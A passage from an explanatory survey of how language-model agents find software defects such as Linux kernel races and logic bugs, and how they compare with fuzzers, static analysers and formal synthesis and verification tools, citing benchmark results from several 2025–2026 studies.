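| 4 | C is last, so it gets the original again | | C |

In step 4, the thread uses memory that the kernel has already released. Each check was correct when the thread made it, since B was last in step 2 and C was last in step 4. The mistake was to repeat the check at every connection while another thread could change the result. The fix changes one line so that the code compares its position with a connection count taken before the loop began.

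A simple lockset check would not have helped much. *CVE-2026-31419 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, notes that the loop runs under RCU, a kernel mechanism that lets threads read a shared list without taking a lock. An analyser that checked only for locks would have to warn about every such loop or ignore them all.

Fuzzers missed the defect for a different reason. Fuzzers guided by code coverage shift away from areas where inputs no longer reach new code. Ordinary inputs already reach the code that sends packets and the code that adds connections. Running the two at the same time reaches no new code until the race happens, so coverage doesn't indicate whether the fuzzer is getting closer to triggering it.

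The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, supplied the missing direction by setting the fuzzer syzkaller to concentrate on the sending and configuration functions. The fuzzer then ran them repeatedly until it hit the right timing. The agent also contributed by diagnosing the crash, since the crash report gave no reliable way to reproduce it and no obvious cause.

Bajaj and colleagues do not describe a controlled test, such as having the fuzzer concentrate on randomly chosen functions. The four years of ordinary fuzzing provide a rough comparison, which suggests that the agent's direction mattered but does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing these particular functions.

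Ordinary fuzzing is also a weak baseline, because researchers have built fuzzers specifically for races. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer first runs pairs of system-call sequences without controlling their timing. It records cases where two threads access the same memory within a short time of each other and at least one of them writes. Only for those cases does it run a second stage, which takes more computation and controls the threads' timing to try to make the two accesses overlap. The fuzzer found 187 data races in eight parts of Linux 6.17. Two earlier race fuzzers found fewer with the same testing budget. The researchers judged 59 of the races harmful and reported them, and developers had confirmed 39 of those when the paper was submitted.

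This fuzzer also uses a language model, but only to suggest more varied system calls. It reports a race only after it detects the accesses overlapping in a real run. Agents can also write tests for concurrent code, and *ConCovUp* (2026) reports that static analysis helps them reach more of the shared memory accesses.

### How often does a model find the same race?

The bonding discovery took many attempts, and one success does not show how often a model would find the same defect again. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan measured that rate for o3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. He gave it code from ksmbd, a file-sharing server in the Linux kernel, in a single prompt with no tools. He tested whether it could find a vulnerability that he had already found by hand, in which the login code releases a user's record while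 other code can still use it.

Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the vulnerability in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan also counts 66 runs in which it reported no bug and 28 false positives, though the three figures add up to 102. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the vulnerability in 3 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines, it found the vulnerability in 1 of 100 runs.

Among the reports from the larger test, however, Heelan noticed a vulnerability he had not known about. Two connections can share one login session. If one logs off, the server waits for that connection's requests to finish and then releases the user's record, but it does not wait for requests on the other connection, which may still be using the record. Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding a vulnerability of this kind. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to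 50.

The new report also showed that his own proposed repair for the login vulnerability was inadequate. The repair cleared the pointer to the record just after releasing the record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the record in the short gap between the two steps. In some earlier reports, o3 had proposed the same repair, and in others it had explained why that repair would fail.

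If runs are independent and each has an 8% chance of finding a defect, 28 runs give a 90% chance of finding it at least once. At a 1% success rate, reaching 90% takes about 230 runs, and each run can add more false reports. Current agents seem to need far fewer attempts, since those in the Windows study had only three runs per object, but those agents also had tools and worked on different code.

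### Reproducing known races in Linux

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that races remain difficult. They gave an agent the patch for a known Linux vulnerability and asked it to write a program that would crash the unpatched kernel. The agent could read the code, run its program in a virtual machine and use a debugger, but it could not search the internet. The 100 vulnerabilities came from a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating attacks on Linux.

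| Model | Races reproduced (of 24) | Other defects reproduced (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, very high reasoning | 7 (29.2%) | 49 (64.5%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning | 5 (20.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

With only 24 races, the percentages are imprecise, but for the stronger model a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The test measures whether an agent can reproduce a defect, which is easier than discovering one because the patch shows roughly where the defect is, but harder because the agent has to make the failure happen. A reviewer could correctly describe a race without triggering it, but developers would then have to judge the claim by reasoning about the code, without a crash to examine.

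Misunderstanding the cause of the vulnerability, rather than timing, explained most of the failures that Pu and colleagues examined closely. They looked at 13 vulnerabilities, not all of them necessarily races, that had a public explanation but that the agent never reproduced under any setting. The agent misunderstood the cause in eight and could not hit the short time window in two, and the test environment was at fault in three. In one case, the agent kept trying to corrupt the type of kernel object mentioned in the patch and its description, but the race corrupted a related object that appeared in neither.

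Using a debugger did not correct such mistakes. Pu and colleagues found that the agent used it mostly to confirm that its program had reached the right code, and removing it lowered the stronger model's overall success rate by only one percentage point. To succeed on races, the agent had to understand which operations needed to overlap and make them overlap.

Repeating the runs helped only briefly. The stronger model reproduced 56 of the 100 vulnerabilities in its first run and 52 in its second, for a combined total of 63. A third attempt at the remaining cases added one more, and further attempts added none. So the calculation for o3 does not apply to every defect, because some have a success rate so close to zero that a model will not find them in a reasonable number of runs.

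Pu and colleagues do not compare the agent with older tools on races separately, so its low rate for races also does not show that older tools do better. Only 3 of the 100 vulnerabilities were among those that the fuzzer Syzbot can discover. That number probably understates what Syzbot can find, because researchers looking for a reward have little reason to submit something it has already reported. On a separate set of 85 vulnerabilities that Syzbot had found, the agent reproduced 57. Those 85 were drawn from a larger set of 100, of which SyzDirect, a fuzzer that aims at the code a patch changes, had reproduced 42.

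Lee and colleagues report a higher success rate on their Windows races. SLYP produced a confirmed crash in 23 of 40 cases with GPT-5.4 and 27 with Opus 4.6. Both models are newer than those Pu and colleagues used, and the Windows races may also have been easier to trigger. Codex and Claude Code confirmed none of the 40 with their basic tools. With SLYP's full set of tools, which included a way to run and debug their programs, Codex confirmed 22 and Claude Code confirmed 26.

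### Short programs with known answers

Both of those studies let the models run code. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, tested whether models could judge from its text alone whether a C program had a given property. They used 500 tasks from an annual competition for verification tools, 100 for each of five properties. One property was the absence of data races, and half of its 100 programs contained a race. The programs had at most 400 lines, and the 14 models answered without tools and with any separate reasoning mode turned off.

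| Model | Races detected, all lengths | Races detected, 101–400 lines | Race-free programs judged correctly, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 93.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 100% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.5% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.0% | 0% | 97.0% |

The weaker models perform far worse on longer programs than on shorter ones, while the best models perform almost equally well on both. The last column is a poor measure on its own, as the weaker models show, because a model that always answered "no race" would score 100% there and detect nothing. Size does not explain the differences, since Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and an OpenAI model with only 20 billion detected 81% of the races.

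The results for longer programs rest on very little data. The percentages imply that only eight of these programs contained a race, with each model trying each program four times. The benchmark also cannot show whether models outperform verification tools, because Bayer and colleagues took the correct answers from those tools. A program of 400 lines is tiny compared with the kernel, where the hard part may be noticing that two distant functions share data.

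On programs of more than 100 lines, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, detected 93.8% of races but 72.5% of memory errors and 70% of failures to terminate.

Bayer and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 3,208 traces from a symbolic execution tool, each recording how a program reached a proven error. With reasoning turned on, the trained model detected 67.3% of violations across the five properties, compared with 49.4% for the original model with reasoning off. Its detection of races rose from 57.5% to 69.0%, even though the tool does not check for races, but this gain was too small to rule out chance. Training on the same programs' source code without the traces made the model worse, so the improvement did not come simply from training on more C code.

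The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the 205 races that the original 14 models missed in one round of testing. In 106 cases, the model had overlooked the situation that triggers the race, and in 27 its reasoning was wrong. In the other 72, it had identified the problem but dismissed it, often because it judged that the program would behave acceptably in practice. Opus 4.7 was one of the models under test, so its classification deserves some caution. But if it is roughly right, in about a third of the missed races the model noticed how the threads could interfere but did not apply the stated definition of a race.

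## Why do language models find defects that the older tools miss?

The best-supported explanation is that a language model can work out what code is meant to do, whereas someone has to tell a classical tool what counts as wrong. An experiment that Anthropic published in December 2026 supports this, since a model found nearly twice as many bugs by reading when the researchers told it which rule the code broke. But the rule alone is not enough, because fuzzing hardly improved when the model had the rule.

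### Rules for every program and rules for one

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties from arbitrary ones. Universal properties are those every program should have, such as memory safety and freedom from data races. Arbitrary properties belong to one program, such as a rule that each voter may vote only once. The makers of an analyser or a fuzzer can build in a check for a universal property once and apply it to every program. For an arbitrary property, somebody has to supply an oracle, a means of telling whether a result is right.

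A generic fuzzer can miss a bug that produces a wrong answer without a crash. An old version of a Rust library for matching text patterns had such a bug. Given the pattern `.abb|b` and the text `zabb`, it returned `b`, which looks like a valid answer, although the whole text matches. One programmer's generic fuzzer missed the bug because it had no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an answer is right. The engineer matklad then wrote another fuzzer, which found a different bug and then this one (*Finding Bugs*, 2026). matklad's main advice for testing algorithms is to compare their answers with answers known to be right, such as those from a slower, simpler version.

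Even checking universal rules can require knowledge of the project. CodeQL found few of the memory leaks in the test by Li and colleagues until they specified which functions reserve and release memory. The agents found most of the leaks without this information, probably because the names of such functions often suggest what they do.

### Learning rules from the code's own habits

Classical program analysis partly addressed this problem in 2001. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Dawson Engler and colleagues at Stanford University inferred rules from the code itself and looked for places that broke them. Some of their checks looked for contradictions, such as a function that uses a pointer to reach memory and then tests whether the pointer is null. Using the pointer makes sense only if the programmer believed it could not be null, while testing it makes sense only if the programmer believed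 it could. A checker can flag the function without determining which belief is wrong.

Other apparent rules might be coincidences. If most of the code that uses a variable holds a certain lock, the lock may protect the variable, or the two may just tend to appear together. Engler and colleagues ranked such cases with a standard statistic:

z = (e/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is how many times the code uses the variable, e is how many of those times it holds the lock, and p is the expected share if there is no rule. With p at 0.9, a lock held 99 times out of 100 gives z = 3, and a lock held 9 times out of 10 gives z = 0. Both cases contain one exception, but the first is much more likely to be a mistake, so it ranks higher. The researchers found hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD with these methods.

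A person still had to supply the form of each rule, such as "this lock protects that variable", and the code had to follow the rule often enough for the statistical checks to infer it. The checks therefore cannot detect a mistake that programmers make everywhere. This could matter for code written by AI, because a model that repeats one mistake in every file leaves no correct majority to compare it with.

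### What a model can infer

A language model has more evidence of what code is meant to do than the older tools have. A function called `withdraw`, a comment that it returns the new balance, the program's manual and similar code in the training data all suggest that two withdrawals of 30 from 100 should leave 40. The model needs no template and no second example from the same project. A reader commenting on LWN's *Firefox* (2026) says the strength of these models is finding code that does something a person is unlikely to have intended. Engler and colleagues used a similar approach, but a language model also learns what is normal from other people's code.

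Some agents turn these inferences into tests. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties that should hold, and writes and runs programs that search for counterexamples. Anthropic reports that the agent found hundreds of potential bugs in widely used libraries such as NumPy and Pandas.

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. The library holds two descriptions of each pixel, which should imply the same number of colour channels, but a malformed colour profile can make one imply 13 and the other 1. The program doesn't fail at that point, because it has only stored two integers. Much later, code in another file runs a loop 13 times over a four-byte buffer and reads past its end. A fuzzer has no basis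 for treating the mismatch as a step towards a fault, but a reader who knows what the numbers mean can see the problem as soon as they differ.

However, an agent that read this code assumed that the numbers had to match and judged the code secure, because it overlooked a wildcard setting that skips the comparison. Luo and colleagues' system, CODE-AUGUR, therefore makes the agent write down the rule it relied on each time it judges code secure. The agent writes the rule as an assertion, a check inside the program that fails visibly when the rule does not hold. A fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail. If the assertion fails, either the program has a bug or the agent's rule was wrong.

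*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on CODE-AUGUR, notes that the rules current models infer are mostly shallow and local, such as limits on an integer or the size of an array. These rules can still be useful. In gpsd, which reads data from satellite-navigation receivers, the agent inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below the capacity of an array. The maintainers had repaired an overflow in one function that used this number, but around ten drivers could still set it too high. An assertion of this rule exposed the incomplete repair and caught further mistakes during four months of fixes.

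### Anthropic's test on 21 logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much the rule matters. Anthropic defines logic bugs as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules, or invariants, that govern how it should work. The experiment used 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the PNG image library image-png, and four from compression programs (three from zstd and one from Brotli).

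The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before the repair. In the blind trials it had to infer the invariant, and in the informed trials the researchers supplied it. The model used four methods:

- In agentic code review, it read the code and looked for bugs.
- In informal correctness proofs, it tried to argue that the code was correct, without a proof assistant to check the argument.
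- In assisted fuzzing, it helped a fuzzer by writing checks for wrong results.
- In symbolic execution, it directed an engine of the kind that KLEE represents.

Each method had three runs per bug, and a bug found in more than one run counted only once. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. After each run, a grader tried the inputs on both the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program. The bug counted as rediscovered if any input gave a different output or return value in the two versions.

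| Method | Found without the invariant (of 21) | Found with the invariant (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

The benchmark is small, but a rise from 11 to 20 would occur by chance no more than about 1% of the time, whichever bugs the two sets have in common. The difference between 11 and 8 in the blind trials could easily be chance, so the results do not show that plain review is better than informal proof when the model has to find the rule for itself.

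The scoring method makes the value of the invariant look somewhat larger than it is. A blind model that finds a different bug gets no credit, because the repair under test does not change the output for that input. Such finds were common. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the models found 316 further bugs in the old versions of the programs, of which 189 were already known or fixed and 127 were not. A model given the invariant therefore learned which bug would earn credit as well as what counted as wrong. It probably also learned where to look. For example, a rule about how a database sorts its results would direct a reader to the sorting code.

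Pogorelec also reports blind code review results for other models, nine in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13. To check for memorisation, the researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it any code. According to Antipov, the newer models remembered some of them, so part of the rise from 1 to 15 may be due to memory. The 127 previously unreported bugs are better evidence of skill, because there were no published descriptions of them for a model to learn.

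### Why the rule did not help the fuzzer

Fuzzing improved only from 0 to 1 in the informed trials, which suggests that a missing rule was not the only thing holding the older methods back. Either the model turned the invariants into poor checks, or the fuzzer's inputs almost never reached the conditions that broke them. The second explanation fits what limits fuzzers elsewhere, since a random input rarely satisfies several narrow conditions at once. A model that understands the code can work backwards from the rule to an input that breaks it. So models seem to do better both because they know what would count as a defect and because they can construct an input that triggers it.

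Symbolic execution is designed to do the second part, so it is more surprising that the engine confirmed only 2 of the 13 bugs the model had already found by reading. But in this experiment a language model operated the engines. An engineer who had spent months adapting a fuzzer or a symbolic execution tool to SQLite might have done far better, and the experiment did not include that comparison. matklad's fuzzer is a small example of what a person can achieve by designing a test around the program, though matklad knew in advance which bug to find and so calls the evidence very weak.

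Fuzzing scored 1 out of 21, whereas Maaz and colleagues' agent found hundreds of potential bugs with property-based testing, which also runs a program on many generated inputs. Perhaps the Python functions were easier to test, since many library functions take a few simple arguments, while a test of SQLite may need a whole database and a suitable query. If so, fuzzing's low score reflects these four programs more than it reflects generated tests in general.

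Anthropic also developed the model, chose the bugs and ran the experiment. That matters less for comparing blind and informed trials, which used the same model, than it would for comparing the model with a competitor's product. Another group would need to repeat the test with other programs, and with experts running the older tools, to show how general the result is.

### Reading capacity, recall and running tests

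A simpler explanation is that models can read far more code than people have time for. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, gives some support to this view. In a statement quoted by LWN, it says that elite researchers find bugs that fuzzers miss, largely by reasoning through the source code, but such researchers are scarce. Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in one release, and had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found.

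Language models find defects that human reviewers missed because the models can read more code. Static analysers already process every line at much lower cost, so reading capacity does not explain why models find more defects than analysers do.

Searching a large program for a bug is nevertheless a separate difficulty from recognising the bug in a short piece of code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which AISLE, a security company, showed smaller models code snippets from Anthropic's published examples to see how much of the analysis they could reproduce. A commenter on LWN objected that AISLE had isolated one vulnerable function and explained its role, whereas Mythos had found the bug on its own. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, makes the same distinction in a benchmark of nine bugs that Mythos had found. Several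 models could identify each bug when pointed to it and told what to look for, so the benchmark tests whether they can find it without that help.

The author believes that all nine of those bugs became public after the models' training data ended. If so, the models did not recognise them from memory. They may still have recognised a familiar type of mistake, a skill that human experts also use. But a model that relies on resemblance will also flag code that merely looks like a known bug. Schneier on Security cites independent research in which models that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in code that developers had already repaired. A reviewer that understood the repair would have stopped reporting the bug. Recognising patterns therefore probably accounts for some of the models' finds and many of their false alarms.

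Agents can also test their suspicions, which clearly improves their reports. radare2, a tool for examining compiled programs, had already undergone years of static analysis and fuzzing when its maintainer received 372 vulnerability reports from an Anthropic scanning service. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports no false positives among them and gives much of the credit to the software around the model, which builds the program, runs it and checks that each fault recurs. Testing is a less convincing explanation for how agents find the defects, because fuzzers run vastly more tests than agents do, and o3 found a new Linux vulnerability for Heelan without running anything.

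### Do agents subsume fuzzing and static analysis?

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek claims more broadly that agents subsume both fuzzing and static analysis. This is right in the sense that an agent can write a fuzzer, run a static analyser and interpret the output, so it can find whatever those tools can find. Anthropic's experiment also suggests that, for logic bugs, a model does better by reading the code than by running an analysis tool.

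The case that reading code makes the older tools unnecessary is much weaker. In the Linux networking race condition that Bajaj and colleagues describe, the agent chose the target but the fuzzer produced the crash. Luo and colleagues support keeping a check that does not rely on a model, because a second model tends to overlook the same corner cases as the first, whereas random inputs do not depend on the first model's assumptions. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found between 34% and 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Atlantis, the system that won a US government competition for automated security tools. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a formal proof about a program's code that revealed a defect ordinary review by Claude had missed.

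Cost is a less persuasive objection. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* calls relying on agents alone unsustainable across million-line repositories, but Codex and Claude Code each cost less than $10 per project for a single pass over the current code that Li and colleagues tested. A thorough search would cost more, but many organisations could afford repeated passes.

One LWN reader asked whether AI review weakens the case for languages such as Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Another replied that it strengthens the case, because attackers will find the remaining bugs sooner, which makes it more valuable to remove whole classes of bugs in advance. A third pointed out that models also find complex logic bugs, which can occur in any language. These two replies describe Hellerstein's two kinds of property. A compiler can enforce a universal rule on every program it accepts,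 but it has no built-in rule for how often a voter may vote. An agent can infer that rule and look for violations. If it reports none, as Luo and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the code is right or the agent's unstated assumptions are wrong.

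## Have language models also overtaken formal program synthesis?

On small problems with a formal specification, language models have roughly caught up with the classical synthesis tools but have not overtaken them everywhere. In a comparison from March 2026, GPT-5 solved 143 of 148 problems in one category, and the classical tool solved 137. In another, GPT-5 solved only 229 of 433, while the classical tool solved 396. Language models can write far larger programs than the classical tools and can work from a request in plain English, but they don't guarantee that the result is correct. Some recent systems therefore have the model write a machine-checked proof along with the code.

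### Extracting a program from a proof

Classical synthesis aims for code that is correct by construction, so that nobody has to search it for defects afterwards. Manna and Waldinger (1980), in *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis*, treat the task as proving the theorem that for every input there is an output that meets the specification. Their 1992 tutorial, *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, requires the proof to be constructive, meaning it must show how to find the output. The synthesiser can then extract a program from the proof.

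Take a function that returns the larger of two integers, x and y. Its result M must satisfy

M ≥ x and M ≥ y and (M = x or M = y)

We can prove that such an M always exists by splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≤ y, then M = y meets every condition, and otherwise M = x does. The split becomes an if-statement, which gives the program "if x ≤ y then y else x".

Finding the proof is the hard part. *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* applies the method to an algorithm that finds a common instance of two expressions, and notes that no synthesis system at the time could derive this algorithm automatically.

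### Propose, check and learn from the mistake

Later tools get more help from the programmer. In Sketch, the programmer writes a program with gaps and some assertions that the finished program must satisfy, and the tool fills the gaps. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues) puts this and similar approaches into a common form. The user supplies a logical formula and a grammar, which is a set of rules for building the allowed expressions. The tool must find an allowed expression that makes the formula true for every input.

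The most popular method is a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The tool proposes a candidate that is right on every example collected so far. A constraint solver then looks for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification, and the tool adds any such input to its examples. Suppose the grammar allows x, y, addition, and if-then-else with ≤ comparisons, and the tool tries shorter expressions first. A run for the maximum function could go like this:

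| Round | Candidate | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | Wrong for x = 0, y = 1: returns 0, which is less than y |
| 2 | y | Wrong for x = 1, y = 0: returns 0, which is less than x |
| 3 | x + y | Wrong for x = 1, y = 1: returns 2, which equals neither |
| 4 | if x ≤ y then y else x | No counterexample exists |

The stored examples save work because the tool can use them to discard expressions without calling the solver. It can discard x + x, for instance, because that expression is wrong for x = 0, y = 1. The solver's last answer covers every pair of integers because the solver analyzes the formula instead of trying inputs one at a time.

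As in the bank example, a weak specification can allow a wrong program. Alur and colleagues give an example of a specification that requires only f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x. The maximum function satisfies both conditions, but so does a function that returns the largest of x, y and 5. A synthesiser could return either one, and both would be correct by construction.

### Why the search gets out of reach

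The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the program. If each line could be any of 20 statements, there would be 3.2 million programs of five lines and about ten trillion of ten lines. Synthesis tools use the stored examples to skip most candidates, but the search still becomes too large as programs get longer.

The choice of grammar therefore matters a lot. In a test on 1,555 problems, *Gradient Descent over Metagrammars for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) reports 685 solved with the default grammar and 831 with a reduced one. Switching to the reduced grammar gained 177 problems and lost 31, presumably because removing rules shrinks the search but sometimes removes the shortest answer. Larger programs also take longer to check, and somebody has to write a complete specification for them.

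### Giving language models the same problems

A language model writes a program piece by piece, using what it learned in training, instead of searching through a grammar. A long program therefore takes more work than a short one, but not astronomically more.

Formal program synthesis has standard problems on which language models can be compared with classical tools. In the competition described in *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2019), five solvers attempted more than 1,600 of them. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares two language models, GPT-5 and the open 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with cvc5 and leading tools for three other kinds of synthesis. The predecessor of cvc5 won four of the five tracks in the 2019 competition.

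| Task | Problems | Classical tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions from a formula and a grammar | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 |
| State machines from temporal logic | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while Qwen could keep trying until the time limit of 10 or 15 minutes. Neither model received feedback on wrong answers. The classical tools ran on much weaker hardware but were usually faster than GPT-5. On the problems they solved, cvc5 took 1.8 seconds on average and GPT-5 took 28.7.

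The limits on output and time do not fully explain GPT-5's low score on state machines. GPT-5 reached the output limit in 72 cases, and the model checker ran out of time on 41 of its answers. Even if all 113 had been right, GPT-5 would have solved 342, fewer than the 354 ltlsynt answers that the checker confirmed. But GPT-5 is now several generations old, and a current model that was given feedback on its mistakes would probably do better.

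The classical tools and the model also fail differently. ltlsynt failed by timing out or crashing, whereas GPT-5 usually failed by giving a wrong answer. In 33 of GPT-5's 35 failures on protocols, the model checker found a counterexample.

All of these tasks are small. GPT-5's solutions to the protocol problems averaged about 70 tokens, or a few lines of text. The comparison therefore does not test the models' main advantage, their ability to write whole applications.

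### How often is concurrent code right?

A model checker can look for faults such as deadlocks and data races without a formal specification. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, used the model checker Java Pathfinder to test 23 language models on 115 concurrency problems in Java. They took 43 of the problems from a textbook and had a language model write the other 72 as variants, which they checked by hand.

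The models wrote 2,645 programs on their first attempts. A little over half compiled, and 829 (31%) also passed the model checker. Small, older models account for many of the failures. GPT-5 did best, with 113 of its 115 programs compiling and 89 (77%) passing. All of Gemini 3 Pro's programs compiled, but only 76 passed. With three attempts per problem, GPT-5 produced at least one passing program for 105 of the 115 problems, although a developer would need the checker to identify it.

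Some of the failures are not concurrency defects. Of the 36 programs by Claude Opus 4.1 that compiled but failed, 12 had a deadlock or a race and 9 stopped with an unhandled error. In the other 15, the checker stopped early, which Huang and colleagues count as a failure.

Some programs that passed were also wrong. The researchers limited the depth and duration of each search, so a pass does not cover every interleaving of a long run. They examined 115 passing programs by hand and found 9 that did not meet the problem's requirements. In one, each thread created its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share. It passed because threads that share nothing cannot have a data race, and nobody had given Java Pathfinder a rule requiring the threads to interact.

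### Writing a proof along with the code

A proof can show that a particular program does what it is supposed to do, if somebody states that purpose formally. In the simplest version, a person supplies the specification and the model writes both the code and the proof, a task researchers call vericoding. When the largest vericoding benchmark appeared, models solved 27% of its problems in the proof assistant Lean.

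*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) repeated the test on 423 of the Lean problems. With five attempts and its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved. Yao then turned reasoning on, showed the model its earlier attempts and Lean's error messages, and gave it a search tool for Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% with 10 calls to the model per problem and 95.0% with 50.

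This is much like the loop that found the maximum function, with a language model proposing candidates and Lean checking them. Feedback seems to matter a great deal. When Egolf and colleagues gave Qwen no feedback, it answered one problem 516 times but produced only two different answers.

CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 problems, also requires the model to write the specification. The model writes a formal specification from an English description of a function and proves that it is equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes the function and proves that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested newer agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 59.

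Many of the remaining failures were due to problems in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. A common mistake was to write "the input is valid and the output is right" instead of "if the input is valid, the output is right". No program can satisfy the first version on an invalid input. Another 13 descriptions had more than one reasonable reading, and two problems depended on unproved mathematical conjectures.

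When the agents could prove their code against their own specifications, Claude Code succeeded on 151 of the 157 problems that were possible, or 96.2%. This figure is less certain than the 59 because it relies on the agent's own judgement that its specifications were reasonable, although the researchers inspected its work.

Claude Code proved 104 programs correct against the reference specifications, including 34 programs for problems whose specifications the audit had found faulty. Lean correctly accepted these proofs because each program met its stated specification.

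### A processor interpreter in half an hour

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) tried the approach on a complete program. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, built an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open design for processors. It took the instruction descriptions from the official manual and worked for less than 30 minutes without human help. It wrote 1,859 lines for the proof assistant Rocq, about half of them specifications and proofs. A translation tool then turned the functions into 2,848 lines of C++.

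For example, one instruction jumps to a computed address and saves the return address. The agent proved that both addresses are correct and that the instruction doesn't change memory or any other register. It also proved properties of the whole interpreter, including that register zero always contains zero.

The proofs do not cover the whole program. Fang and Xiong assume that the translation to C++ is correct, and the 88 lines of C++ that handle input and output have no proof. To check the complete program, they ran 265 tests and fuzzed it for 12 hours without finding a failure, but the fuzzing checked only for crashes and hangs, and a language model wrote the tests. If the agent misread the manual, the same mistake could appear in the specification, the code and the tests. A test suite from an independent source would have been a better check.

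Fang and Xiong also had the agent try the task in Dafny, a language that hands proofs to an automatic solver, but the agent did not finish in 30 minutes. When the solver timed out, it gave the agent no useful information, whereas Rocq shows which part of a proof is still open. This plausibly explains the failure, but they ran the agent only once with each tool.

### What the near-perfect scores measure

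The scores of 95% and 96% come from problems that suit this approach unusually well. CLEVER's functions come from a public set of short Python exercises, so the models may have seen solutions in training, though not necessarily proofs. Yao considers the vericoding benchmark nearly saturated and calls for harder problems from modern code. Sosso and colleagues want tests that cover several functions or a whole repository.

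A high success rate on single functions does not guarantee a high success rate on large programs. If a program had 100 functions and each proof had an independent 95% chance of success, the agent would complete all of them only 0.6% of the time. In practice the agent would do better, because the proof assistant shows which proofs are unfinished and the agent can spend longer on them. The RISC-V interpreter is evidence that an agent can sometimes finish a whole project. But its core is a set of functions that each turn one machine state into another, with no threads, networks or older code to work around.

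Real software also rarely comes with a formal specification, and writing one is harder than the scores suggest. Half of the specifications in CLEVER contained errors, even though they described functions that a programmer could write in a few lines. A payment system or a web browser would need far longer specifications, with many more places to make the same mistakes.

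## Can AI make formal proof affordable for real software?

Language models have made machine-checked proofs much cheaper to write, and they are now cheap enough for some ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs that parts of 123 open-source libraries cannot crash, within stated limits. The proofs do not cover concurrency or show that the libraries give the right answers. People still have to decide what to prove, which several verification teams now see as the harder part.

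### What a proof used to cost

The usual benchmark for the effort of formal proof is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers completed a proof of its C code in 2009. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) puts that effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, so on average each line needed about 23 lines of proof, and a year of one expert's work covered fewer than 450 lines of code.

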